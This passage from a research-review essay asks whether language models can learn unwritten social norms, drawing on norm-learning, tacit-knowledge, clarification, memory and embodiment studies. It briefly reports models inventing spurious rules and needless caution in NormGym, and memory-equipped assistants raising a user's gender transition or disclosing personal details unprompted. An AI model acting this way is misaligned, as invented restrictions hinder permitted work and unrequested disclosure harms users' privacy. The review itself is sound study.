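| Minimum count | Use "correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control of the whole text | Stay under 30 words | 32% |
| Substitution | Write "velmish" for "a" | 30% |
| Exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17% |

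The lowest scores may reflect failures to keep track as much as ignorance of the norm. A model can know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still lose count. Other gaps in compliance have nothing to do with how hard a norm is to infer. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit complied 62% of the time when messages had to begin with "gramblix", but 2% when they had to begin with "zorbax". Wynn and colleagues suggest that how a model splits a word into tokens, or which messages it saw, can matter as much as the rule itself.

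### Copying the habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues most emphasize a further result about over-imitation, psychologists' term for copying actions that serve no purpose. In this version, members had personal habits on top of the shared norm. If the norm was to include a lightning bolt, one member might also use stars, and another might keep using the word "side". Nobody refused to answer a newcomer who left these habits out. A careful observer could tell the habits from the norm because, for example, a member who never used stars still got answers.

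The modules tended to copy habits along with the norm. Those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. One Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but its rule also required stars, "side" and "velmish". It also invented a purpose for each symbol, assigning lightning bolts to paragraphs and stars to secondary points in lists. The two designs that take refusals into account, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied somewhat less.

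A newcomer loses nothing by copying a star but a lot by being excluded, so copying everything could be a sensible precaution. The researchers therefore gave copying a downside by capping messages at 200 words, telling both the newcomer and the module about the cap, and giving the members long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that understood the situation would have skipped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, accuracy and compliance both fell steeply for nearly every module and model, and with Gemma 4 31B they fell by more than half.

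Wynn and colleagues infer from these drops that the modules kept copying. This is the most likely explanation, since the drops were largest where copying had been worst. But a sonnet in the transcripts also makes a small symbol harder to spot, which could lower compliance without any copying.

The prompts explain part of the over-imitation. Direct Edit's prompt requires a draft consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, and a member's stars are one of those patterns, so a model that copies them is following the prompt. The Contrastive design has a different flaw, since its editing prompt requires plain text with no special characters, but 16 of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. Theory of Mind gives the fairest test, because its prompt is to identify what is present in *every* member's messages and absent from the newcomer's. A model that applied this instruction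 correctly would have left out the stars, so in that case the over-long rule was a real error of inference.

### Children copy too

Children also over-imitate. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts the experiment that started this research, in which three- and four-year-olds watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied even the steps that plainly did nothing. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop steps they recognise as irrelevant.

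One explanation for why children copy useless steps is that they take them for a norm. *The rationality of (over)imitation* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) reports that when a puppet takes the next turn and leaves out a useless step, children often object, without prompting, that it has made a mistake. Children also don't seem confused about how the box works. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* found that children who copied an unnecessary action rated it as more irrational than did children who hadn't copied it. Some psychologists still think that children misread the useless steps as necessary.

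If the norm explanation is right, over-imitation in children is an early form of normative competence. Wynn and colleagues argue that models differ from children because they don't copy selectively. They cite a 2016 experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant a material loss. The models seemed to keep copying regardless of such losses.

Adults are not always so selective. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports an experiment with a transparent puzzle box at a zoo, where visitors did not know they were being studied. A stranger who seemed to be another visitor opened the box once, using some pointless steps, and walked away. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied those steps, although no group was enforcing them.

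The tasks also differ. The children had to judge which actions a box requires, while the models had to judge which features of a text a group enforces. A direct comparison would require putting people in the debating community with the same transcripts and word limit, but Wynn and colleagues did not test people.

### Stronger models and clearer sanctions

The modules' limits matter more than the newcomer's small size, because with a module in place a different model did the inferring and editing. Even Gemma 4 31B, which complied about twice as often as the other two, is far weaker than the models in the 2026 disputes over credit, so a stronger model might do better.

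The sanction also gave very little information. Groups often punish people with silence, as Wynn and colleagues point out, but a newcomer at work can usually ask a friendly colleague what went wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists seeking such information among the abilities a competent agent needs. In the debating community, a newcomer that asked would only have received another "No response."

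*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second experiment that Hadfield co-wrote, deals with both problems. It places a newcomer in a simulated café with several other agents. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and the café has one hidden norm from a set of 50. For example, everyone may have to leave by the left door, queue in a zigzag, or sit in the area for their shirt colour. Anyone who breaks the norm immediately gets a red X that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and states its guess at each step, so it knows there is a norm to look for. *NormGym* then tests the newcomer in new episodes where the shortest route would break the norm.

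Claude Opus 5 finished its errand without a violation in 55.3% of these episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four smaller open models almost never did. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in finding the norm. The gap of about 47 points is a rough measure of ε for that model.

Li and colleagues report a human score of 88.0%, which counts only the best performance on each norm, from an average of four participants per norm. It shows that people can solve the task, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

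These results rule out the claim that models cannot learn a community's norms at all. Opus 5 learned arbitrary rules from scratch more than half the time, and its score fell only to 51.3% when the researchers moved the model from the café to an unfamiliar place with the same norm.

Over-imitation also looks less severe. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra, unpunished habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the actual norm about doors. The test probably overstates the model's ability, because it included only norms the model had already found.

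The models' stated beliefs were less accurate than their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs as spurious. In one case, Opus 5 correctly worked out the shape of a queue but added spurious rules about an exit route and several areas to avoid. Models are not sanctioned for needless caution like this, so they get no feedback that would correct it.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

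The strongest models still have trouble learning from what others do. Li and colleagues found that models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after seeing someone else's, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then observed other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but revised this belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with learning from their own mistakes.

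Part of this difference may come from the information the models were given. According to the paper's appendix, a model's memory held the last ten steps, each marked with whether the newcomer was sanctioned, and a few older sanctioned steps. The prompt also described sanctions on the newcomer in words, while sanctions on others appeared as marks in the picture. This made a model's own violations easier to learn from. It doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, because the 173 moves took place over 56 steps, so ten steps would have contained about 30 counterexamples on average.

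A machine can in principle learn norms by watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer explicit rules by observing experienced members of a group and updating their beliefs. These agents learned norms rapidly without any sanctions, helped by a built-in assumption that the group follows rules of a certain form. Language models might acquire something similar through training, but the one attempt so far achieved little. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on some of their norms, and its score on unfamiliar norms of the same kind rose from zero to 13.7% at best. It still learned almost nothing from watching others, though a larger model might respond better.

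This weakness would matter more in ordinary life than in the simulated café, where every violation brings an immediate and visible penalty. People often don't confront offenders, as the Dutch diary study found, so a newcomer who learns mainly from being corrected will miss most of what a group could teach.

### Silly norms and real etiquette

Both experiments sensibly use meaningless norms, since a model could follow a familiar norm without learning anything. But most etiquette has a purpose, and newcomers who understand it can work out many of the norms themselves. Someone who knows that mathematicians care about who had an idea first can infer that a colleague's unpublished idea deserves a mention. Nobody could infer "velmish" this way. The scores therefore probably understate how well a model would do in a real mathematics department, except on arbitrary conventions such as the colour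 of mourning.

In the case of Tom's email, the capability view predicts that even with the mailing list's archive, the assistant will fail to notice that nobody replies publicly to a death notice. *NormGym* makes this plausible, because it found that models made the least use of evidence from what other people do and refrain from doing, and this norm shows up only in that evidence.

The view does much less to explain the missing reference to Cohn and Miller. The professional codes require a citation for a borrowed step, so a model doesn't have to infer the rule from sanctions. It could still misjudge the unwritten part, such as how standard a tool must be before authors stop citing its source.

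## The view that models are not given the context people share

Suppose Tom had given the notice about Maria's husband to a human temp on their first morning, with no introduction to the department and only the instruction to reply. The temp might well have written to all 300 people too. Nobody would conclude that the temp lacked social ability, because the temp had never met Maria and didn't know how the department used its mailing list. By the second month the temp would know these things, but an assistant that keeps nothing between sessions still would not.

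The paper *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares coding agents in large companies to newly hired engineers, who guess at conventions, break unstated norms and take up senior colleagues' time with corrections. Engineers get past this stage in weeks or months. On this view, models make social mistakes because of the input they are given, and people with only that input would make the same mistakes.

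That prediction does not always hold. In the simulated café of *NormGym*, people and models both started with no information about the hidden norm, and the best human participants did far better than the best model. But few real situations are like the café, where newcomers could see everything they needed.

### Knowledge that stays in conversation

The sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne make the most developed case that text leaves out what matters. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), they argue that scientific knowledge starts in talk among small groups of experts who trust each other. Only some of it gets written down, usually later. Until then it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a practice.

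One of their examples is an early type of gas laser, the TEA laser. Many scientists who tried to build one from a circuit diagram put its heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, and the laser didn't work. Groups who had learned from the owners of a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which mattered because a long lead has too much inductance, the property that resists rapid changes in current. A group could follow the custom successfully without knowing the reason for it. The explanation was published later, but by then scientists elsewhere in the field had new customs that nobody had written about.

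Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as part of this conversation, once the writers know each other in person. So part of the obstacle is access, since a model can read an email if someone shows it one. But they doubt that access alone would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still lacked the general apprenticeship in physics that the physicists had all been through. If that is right, a few extra documents in a context window would not make up for the missing background.

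### The paper that physicists ignored

In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists nevertheless decided not to follow it up. Collins put together eight reasons from their answers and from his own knowledge of the field. He and Thorne regard nearly all of them as tacit, but text could supply more of them than this suggests:

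| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could text supply it? |
|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | Partly. Citations reveal which journals a field reads, but not everything its students learn to disregard |
| Tacit aspects of the style | Partly. Models have read many papers, both mainstream and fringe, but this one looked professional |
| They had never heard of the journal | Yes, from how rarely mainstream papers cite it |
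| They had never heard of the author | Yes, from the author's publications and citations |
| They had never come across this article or a similar one by the author | Yes, with a search |
| The author had little record of scientific accomplishment | Mostly. Publications are public, but a reputation for careless work may not be |
| The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited each other | Yes. A program could count the citations, though it is hard to say how many are too many |
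| It was a typical anti-relativity paper, of a kind long past its sell-by date | Yes. The dispute is old and people have written a great deal about it |

If a physicist hasn't heard of a journal, that is useful evidence that it hasn't published important results, because news of them would probably have reached the physicist. A model may have read the obscure journal in training along with the famous ones, so it would have to rely on something else, such as how often physicists cite the journal.

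Text works well here largely because the dispute is old. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might derive similar criteria from the written record, but they object that such criteria would also exclude radical new ideas, which have no citations yet. Physicists sometimes consider a wild idea because they respect the person behind it, as they did when Joe Weber claimed that one type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. A physicist who is unsure about a new claim can also ask a colleague down the corridor.

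Collins and Thorne base all this on how physicists work, and their tests on models concerned other questions. In April 2025, they gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall puzzle set after an apocalypse. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box then doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. All 20 models still recommended switching in the new version, whereas all ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

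This is weak evidence that the models lacked context. Any large collection of text includes the facts that goats give milk and that cars need fuel, so the models more likely failed to recognise that these facts applied. The comparison with people was also loose. Collins and Thorne explained the standard solution to the human participants beforehand, which may have made them look for a twist. They also excluded four of the 14 replies.

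Collins and Thorne also claim that models fail at any kind of question that people have not yet discussed in writing. The mathematical results of 2026 refute this as a general claim. They make an exception for sciences whose methods are so settled that progress consists of solving set puzzles, and they might include mathematics. But Fournier-Facio thought the main novelty of the non-sofic proof was a statement that experts might never have thought of making, and coming up with such a statement does not seem like solving a set puzzle.

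### Unwritten rules in written records

Unwritten rules can leave traces in writing, and software projects are a good place to look for such rules because an agent can read every file. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on tasks from specialised projects, and it solved 19.1% of them. Giving it the source code of every component the correct solution depended on raised this only to about 23%.

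In one case the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. The project's developers also register the engine's language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program look it up, but the agent didn't. No document mentions this custom, and the agent's reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a gap. Jiang and colleagues conclude that an agent without tacit knowledge doesn't look for it, because it has no indication that anything is missing.

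But the other parts of the program do consult the directory, so a careful enough reader could have worked out the custom from the code. Someone could likewise work out the custom on Tom's mailing list by reading its archive carefully.

Models can sometimes extract know-how of this kind. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how tutors respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics, which takes tact as well as knowledge of the subject. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, written tutoring conversations with responses from both novices and experts, and had it describe the steps the experts followed. Novices who received the model's description wrote better responses than novices who received steps that other researchers had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors. The advantage depended on the model having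 seen the conversations, and came mainly from the experts' phrasing.

So a record of what experts do may still contain what they can't put into words. This narrows Collins and Thorne's argument to practices that leave no record, or whose record nobody gives to the model. Conversations in a corridor usually leave no record, and an assistant can use a department's email archive only if it has access.

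### What users leave unsaid

Ordinary requests also depend on things the speaker expects the listener to know or find out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 such requests on a simulated iPhone. One user wants to share a colleague's earbuds so they can listen to a podcast together. The agent has to connect the earbuds, but should also make both earbuds play the same sound and correct a volume setting that favours one ear. Another user asks the agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier, and would expect it to remove the internal comments about pricing first.

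A model passed a scenario only if it met every requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of them, compared with 39.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the scenarios about privacy and security, which come closest to etiquette, GPT-5.2-pro passed 47.8%. Newer models may do better, but progress wasn't steady. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5%.

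These percentages do not measure how often models fail in daily use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also report no human score. The designers made sure that an agent could discover each hidden requirement by looking around the phone, but in 156 partly successful attempts, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that agents often acted without checking things like the calendar or the current settings.

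The agents also could not ask the user questions. A human assistant unsure about the pricing comments would probably ask.

### What mathematicians know about each other

The context view applies most to the parts of attribution that depend on knowing people. Specialists often know who is close to proving a result because they have heard the person's talks or travelled with them. The duty to give credit covers unpublished results, including some that a model may have no way to read about. For example, somebody in the field might have known that Thom was working on matching expanders, but a model with only the published literature would not.

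Mathematicians also have folklore, results and arguments that specialists use but nobody has published. An author trained in the field knows to write that such a lemma is well known to experts. A model that derives the lemma may present it as new if it finds no source, or may credit whoever first wrote it down, who may never have claimed to have invented it.

Before publication, an author who learns that someone else is about to finish the same result may offer to release both papers together. Whether this is a kindness, an obligation or an attempt to apply pressure depends on how the two know each other and what they have said before. People hear this kind of news by word of mouth, as OpenAI heard a rumour before its work on Navier–Stokes. Only a company's staff can write to a rival, so a model can hardly be blamed if they don't.

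None of this explains the missing reference to Cohn and Miller. Their paper is published on the open web, so it isn't hidden context, and a simple search would have found it without any acquaintance with the authors. If the model had no web access while writing, it lacked a search tool. Collins and Thorne say that models are becoming better than people at librarianship, so on their account a model should get a published source right.

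### Noticing the gap and asking

Defenders of the capability view can accept that models often lack context but still argue that a competent newcomer notices when context is missing and asks for it. Several recent experiments test whether models do this.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. A complete request might be to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. One version hides the goal by asking the model to "work on" the article, but keeps the other details. A vaguer version says only "Help me work on this article". Seven models asked a question in fewer than 11% of cases. With the vaguer version, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. The vaguer version does call for a question, but the more detailed one may not, since most people would guess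 that five bullet points on an article means a summary.

A prompt that encouraged questions made one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask far more often. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the ability was there but suppressed. Their other figures make this doubtful:

| Qwen3.5-27B | Goal hidden | Goal and details hidden | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
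| Special training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the prompt, the model asked about complete requests nearly as often as about vague ones. It was more willing to ask, but hardly better at telling when a question was needed. Training did teach it the difference, at least for requests of this kind, but on a separate set of ambiguous questions it had not trained on, it asked only 16.3% of the time.

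Stronger models have a similar difficulty when they act for a user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a simulated phone, a record of 3,051 things its owner had done, and 130 incomplete requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. An agent can find the restaurant in the record, but it has to ask the owner for the time and the number of people. Claude Opus 5, which did best, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but asked for only about 44% of the details it could not have known. It got everything right in 47.7% of the tasks.

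Some agents recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Others accepted the travel dates the app had already filled in, without treating them as a choice. When Claude Sonnet 5 was required to look for gaps and ask about them before starting, it asked for 85.0% of the necessary details, up from 25.7%. It got everything right in 53.8% of tasks, up from 39.2%, but most of its questions were now unnecessary.

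Agents asked more than twice as many questions when the owner's preferred option turned out to be unavailable, so they respond to obvious obstacles. But a breach of etiquette seldom involves such an obstacle. For example, no error message appeared when the assistant sent its note to 300 people.

Recent models do much better when a gap is easy to see. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off half of the user's final message in 50 medical conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 responded appropriately in 94% of them, GPT-5.5 in 86%, Grok 4.3 in 84% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 72%, though the rates depended on which judge scored the responses. A message that stops halfway probably looks incomplete, whereas "reply" looks like a complete instruction.

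Instructions also strongly affect whether a model fills a gap by guessing. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), models answered questions that their reference material only partly covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover. Adding a one-sentence instruction to keep to the material reduced this to zero, so the model could hold back when told to. But it could check what the material said, which an assistant can't do with the customs of a department it has never encountered.

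Human newcomers have an advantage here because they know they are new. That alone would probably make them hesitate before writing to a whole department, even if they hadn't noticed a particular gap in their knowledge. Developers could train models to be similarly cautious, but the models would then ask more unnecessary questions.

### Memory across sessions

According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now carry memories from one conversation to the next. In Clark's terms, this gives an assistant and its user some personal common ground. It adds less communal common ground, because Tom's past chats would reveal his department's customs only if he had mentioned them.

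Memory helps a model with details it can infer from past events. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from the phone's record, its score on these details rose from 35% to 63%. The full record didn't raise that score further. The model's score on details that only the owner knew barely changed, and with the full record it asked for 21.2% of them, down from 33.6% with no record. Having a lot of information about someone seems to make a model less likely to ask for what is missing.

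How a system stores earlier sessions also matters. *RPMem* (2026) describes a trained memory that condenses them. Across five models, this memory improved accuracy by about 6 to 20 percentage points compared with giving the model either no history or the full history, whichever worked better.

But memory can also make models tactless in new ways. In one example from *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a quiet Saturday plan that will help them "feel like myself again". The assistant has a record of the user's hobbies and their gender transition. It could suggest sketching and a bike ride, or it could bring up the transition, which the user hadn't mentioned. Xu and colleagues scored such unrequested use of a user's history from 0 to 100. Without memory, all four models scored 0.3 or less. With the full history, GPT-5.4-mini scored 11.2, and the other three, including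 Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 70.9 and 83.0.

An earlier benchmark, CIMemories, tested whether models with memory disclose personal details to people who shouldn't receive them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites its finding that leading models did so at rates of up to 69%. These models had plenty of context about the user but misjudged which parts were appropriate to share.

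In Xu and colleagues' experiment, one sentence of instruction brought the scores back down to 0.3 or less. That sentence states the norm, so the result mostly shows that the models can follow the norm when told. They did much worse when the user had reopened a sensitive subject and the right response was to discuss only what the user had raised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond that in 80% of 40 such cases.

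## The view that models lack senses and a body

Suppose Tom had visited Maria instead of having an assistant write to her. He would have lowered his voice at the door and sat down when she pointed to a chair. If she had looked out of the window without speaking, he would probably have waited, and if she had started stacking the cups, he would have got up to leave. A transcript of the visit might contain little more than "I'm so sorry" and "Thank you for coming".

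Much etiquette depends on the senses and the body. People judge how close to stand, how long to look at someone, when to speak and which things in a room they may touch, and they watch the other person's face for a reaction. Models learn mostly from text and usually act through text. Some people conclude that nothing without a body could acquire any social skill. A more modest view is that a model can learn the norms from language but will miss facts it would need to see or hear.

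### Dreyfus, Collins and the case of Madeleine

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that intelligence requires a body. In *What Computers Can't Do*, first published in 1972, he claimed that even a computer with wheels and working arms would lack the kind of body that lets people anticipate events and respond to them.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, applied this to manners, using an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In some societies a person who receives a gift must later give a different one in return. Handing back an identical object at once amounts to refusing the gift. Dreyfus thought that people who grow up with this custom respond to the occasion by giving something suitable, without working out the right delay from rules. A person with enough skill can even invent a new occasion for a gift, and others will recognise afterwards that it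 was appropriate.

Dreyfus was arguing against Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who was building a huge database of common-sense facts. One of Lenat's examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." If the second sentence is changed to "She pressed her nose up against it," then "it" refers to the window. Dreyfus suggested that readers get this right by imagining what it is like to want something behind glass.

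Lenat's side cited Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks had written about, as a counterexample. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille, but she spoke fluently and had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she was nothing like a computer because she had feelings, a body that people could move around, and long practice dealing with others, all of which may have helped her imagine what the books described.

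Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied gravitational-wave physicists, agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but doubted that computers could become intelligent, because he thought they could not be socialised. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints his argument, which starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion. Dreyfus's explanation was that a lion's knees don't bend as ours do, so it would have no concept of a chair. Collins thought this confused the individual with the community. A language has a word for chairs because most of its speakers sit down. If a lion cub could talk and grew up among people, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do. On this "minimal embodiment" argument, an individual needs only enough of a body to join in the conversation.

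Collins had some evidence from his own career. After nearly a decade among the physicists, he passed as one of them in an imitation game, in which judges try to tell a real member of a group from a pretender by their answers. The test excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious differences in style. In 2007 he and Robert Evans began similar tests with people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected to find a limit to what someone can learn from talk alone, and were surprised to find none. They admit that Sacks's account of Madeleine is not a reliable source, because Sacks was writing for a different purpose.

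Collins later gave some ground. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, calls his earlier agreement with Lenat "over-hasty" and separates three things that people can mean by a body:

- The **individual body** is the one a particular person has. Madeleine's could do very little.
- The **species body** is the kind of body that a species evolved with, and that shaped its brain. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes without ever learning to talk, and Collins attributes this to their brains.
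- The **generalised body** is a basic set of senses, including a sense of movement, of up and down, and of front and back.

Madeleine's case suggests that a person can understand activities they can't take part in, but it does not settle what a machine can learn, because she had a human brain and a generalised body and a computer has neither. Collins leaves open whether a machine with a sufficiently human-like brain could learn a culture from conversation alone. He thinks those who say such a machine would need a generalised body have to show why.

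Language models now handle sentences like the one about Mary, though they have neither a body nor Lenat's database. This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary sentences are unintelligible to anything that can't imagine pressing its nose against glass. The gift example holds up better, partly because it involves two abilities. The first is judging how long to wait and what to give, which people can discuss and so could learn from talk. The second is doing the right thing at the right moment in someone's presence. Collins never claimed that talk could teach this second ability, and says that nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. If Tom asks an assistant what to bring Maria, the assistant needs only the first ability, but a robot that hands her the flowers needs both.

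Collins also uses "immersion" to mean more than reading. His learner spends years talking with members of the community, which a model has not done even if it has read everything the community has written.

### What blind people know about sight

People who have never seen offer a more systematic test than Madeleine. Some psychologists used to think that visual words were empty when blind people used them. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* describes a study by Cutsforth, published in 1951, in which blind children listed the attributes of various objects. Children blind from birth gave visual attributes in 48% of their answers, and Cutsforth concluded that talking about things they had never experienced was harming their thinking. Later studies weakened this conclusion, and one found no difference between blind and sighted children in a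 word-association test.

Blind adults know a good deal about what visual words mean. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. Blind adults' brains also respond differently to "rainbow" than to an abstract word such as "freedom", so they don't seem to treat a rainbow as an abstraction. But their response to "rainbow" also differs from their response to "rain", which they can feel and hear. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that blind people understand difficult sentences better than sighted people do, possibly because brain areas usually used for vision help them with language.

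In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people silently acted out words and listed the features of things. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge but differed most on animals, for which blind participants listed fewer perceptual features. Blind participants acted out objects that people can handle about as often as sighted participants did.

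These findings support Collins in that they show language can convey much of what people normally learn by sight. They don't show that it could replace every sense at once. A blind child hears voices tighten, bumps into furniture, and learns from other people's reactions when a remark has gone wrong. A model that learns only from text has none of these experiences. The studies also tested knowledge of what words mean, which is different from knowing how to behave at a funeral.

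Following etiquette can require perception as well as knowledge. A blind guest may know that a host who keeps glancing at the clock wants people to leave, and still miss the glances. A model without a camera would miss them too, however much it has read about hosts.

### The same stories in words and pictures

Many models now accept images, so researchers can test how much information the models get from them. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on the same short stories, presented as text and as comic strips. The stories covered five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering in a park, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person.

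Each norm appeared in six versions. In two, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In three, a character broke it, and bystanders did nothing, gave gentle advice or scolded the offender. In the sixth, someone also punished the bystanders who had let the offence pass. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories, then described each one as four scenes and drew them as a four-panel strip. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone scolded the offender.

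| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3. GPT-4o answered 240 questions in each format and made three mistakes on the text and 18 on the images. Chowdhury and colleagues had another program draw the littering stories to check whether GPT-4o had an advantage on pictures it had drawn itself, and GPT-4o still did best.

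The experiment can't show that models understand norms better without pictures and so don't need them, because every picture illustrated a story that already existed in words. A strip contained at most the same information as the text, and could easily contain less. In one story a man "offers a meaningful gesture of praise" to a woman who has used a bin. A reader learns from the sentence that the gesture is praise, while someone looking at the strip has to work this out from a drawing of a hand and a face, just as a guest at a real party would have to interpret the real gesture.

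The lower image scores therefore mostly reflect how well the models extracted a story from a picture. Some of the pictures were probably also unclear. An outside evaluator who answered the questions about knocking agreed with the researchers' answers on all the text questions but only 95.83% of the image questions. To find out whether images are necessary, researchers would have to compare a recording of a real event with a transcript of what people said.

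### Norms in first-person video

Video of real events comes closer to this. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, so the wearer has a reason to help and a reason to keep a safe distance. The model chooses the best next action from five options and then the best justification. The questions cover politeness, privacy, personal space, cooperation and other norms.

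People got both parts right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, managed 53.7%. Some models answered the questions under three conditions:

| Model | Question only | With a written description | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |

The video clearly helped, which is the opposite of the result with the comic strips. This is partly because Rezaei and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer without seeing anything. The written descriptions, which Gemini 1.5 Flash generated, may also have left out important details. Even so, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 41.5% with the descriptions alone, slightly more than GPT-4o scored with the video. The descriptions evidently contained much of the relevant information, but GPT-4o could not make much use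 of it.

Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks. Fewer than a quarter of the errors were perception errors. More than 70% concerned the norms, such as misjudging which actions were sensible or which of two norms mattered more.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers. In *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed EgoNormia's official answers and often disagreed with them, mainly because they thought safety and coordination should have counted for more. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer was to rake up the clippings, although the person was still mowing. These disagreements are hard to reconcile with a human score of 92.4%, unless people can agree on the best of five options without thinking it a good one.

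In *NoRA*'s own test, models see about five seconds of video as still frames and must propose actions themselves, with the visible facts and reasons that support them. The score, from 0 to 1, measures agreement with a reference that people prepared or reviewed. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.385, but that is not the percentage of the time it behaved reasonably. When three people each suggested an action for 30 of the clips, their suggestions scored only 0.257 against the reference. On a similar measure across the whole set, the models scored between 0.281 and 0.386. The scores are more useful for comparing parts of the task. GPT-5.2 scored 0.423 for naming relevant facts and 0.368 for proposing suitable actions, so here too seeing was not the weakest point.

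In a pilot study, *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an incorrect option to 543 EgoNormia questions. GPT-4o chose this option 10.1% of the time when it was an action from an unrelated video, but 35.0% of the time when it was an action visible in the same video. A Gemini model chose the same-video action 51.6% of the time. Recognising what was happening in the video misled the models, because the question was what the person wearing the camera *should* do next.

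### Seeing something and seeing that it matters

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what newer models do when nobody mentions a norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned actions in 550 simulated scenes, using a first-person picture and a copy with the objects labelled. Each scene had an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, which the model could reach politely or rudely. The norms included waiting in a queue, not interrupting people, staying out of private rooms and washing used dishes.

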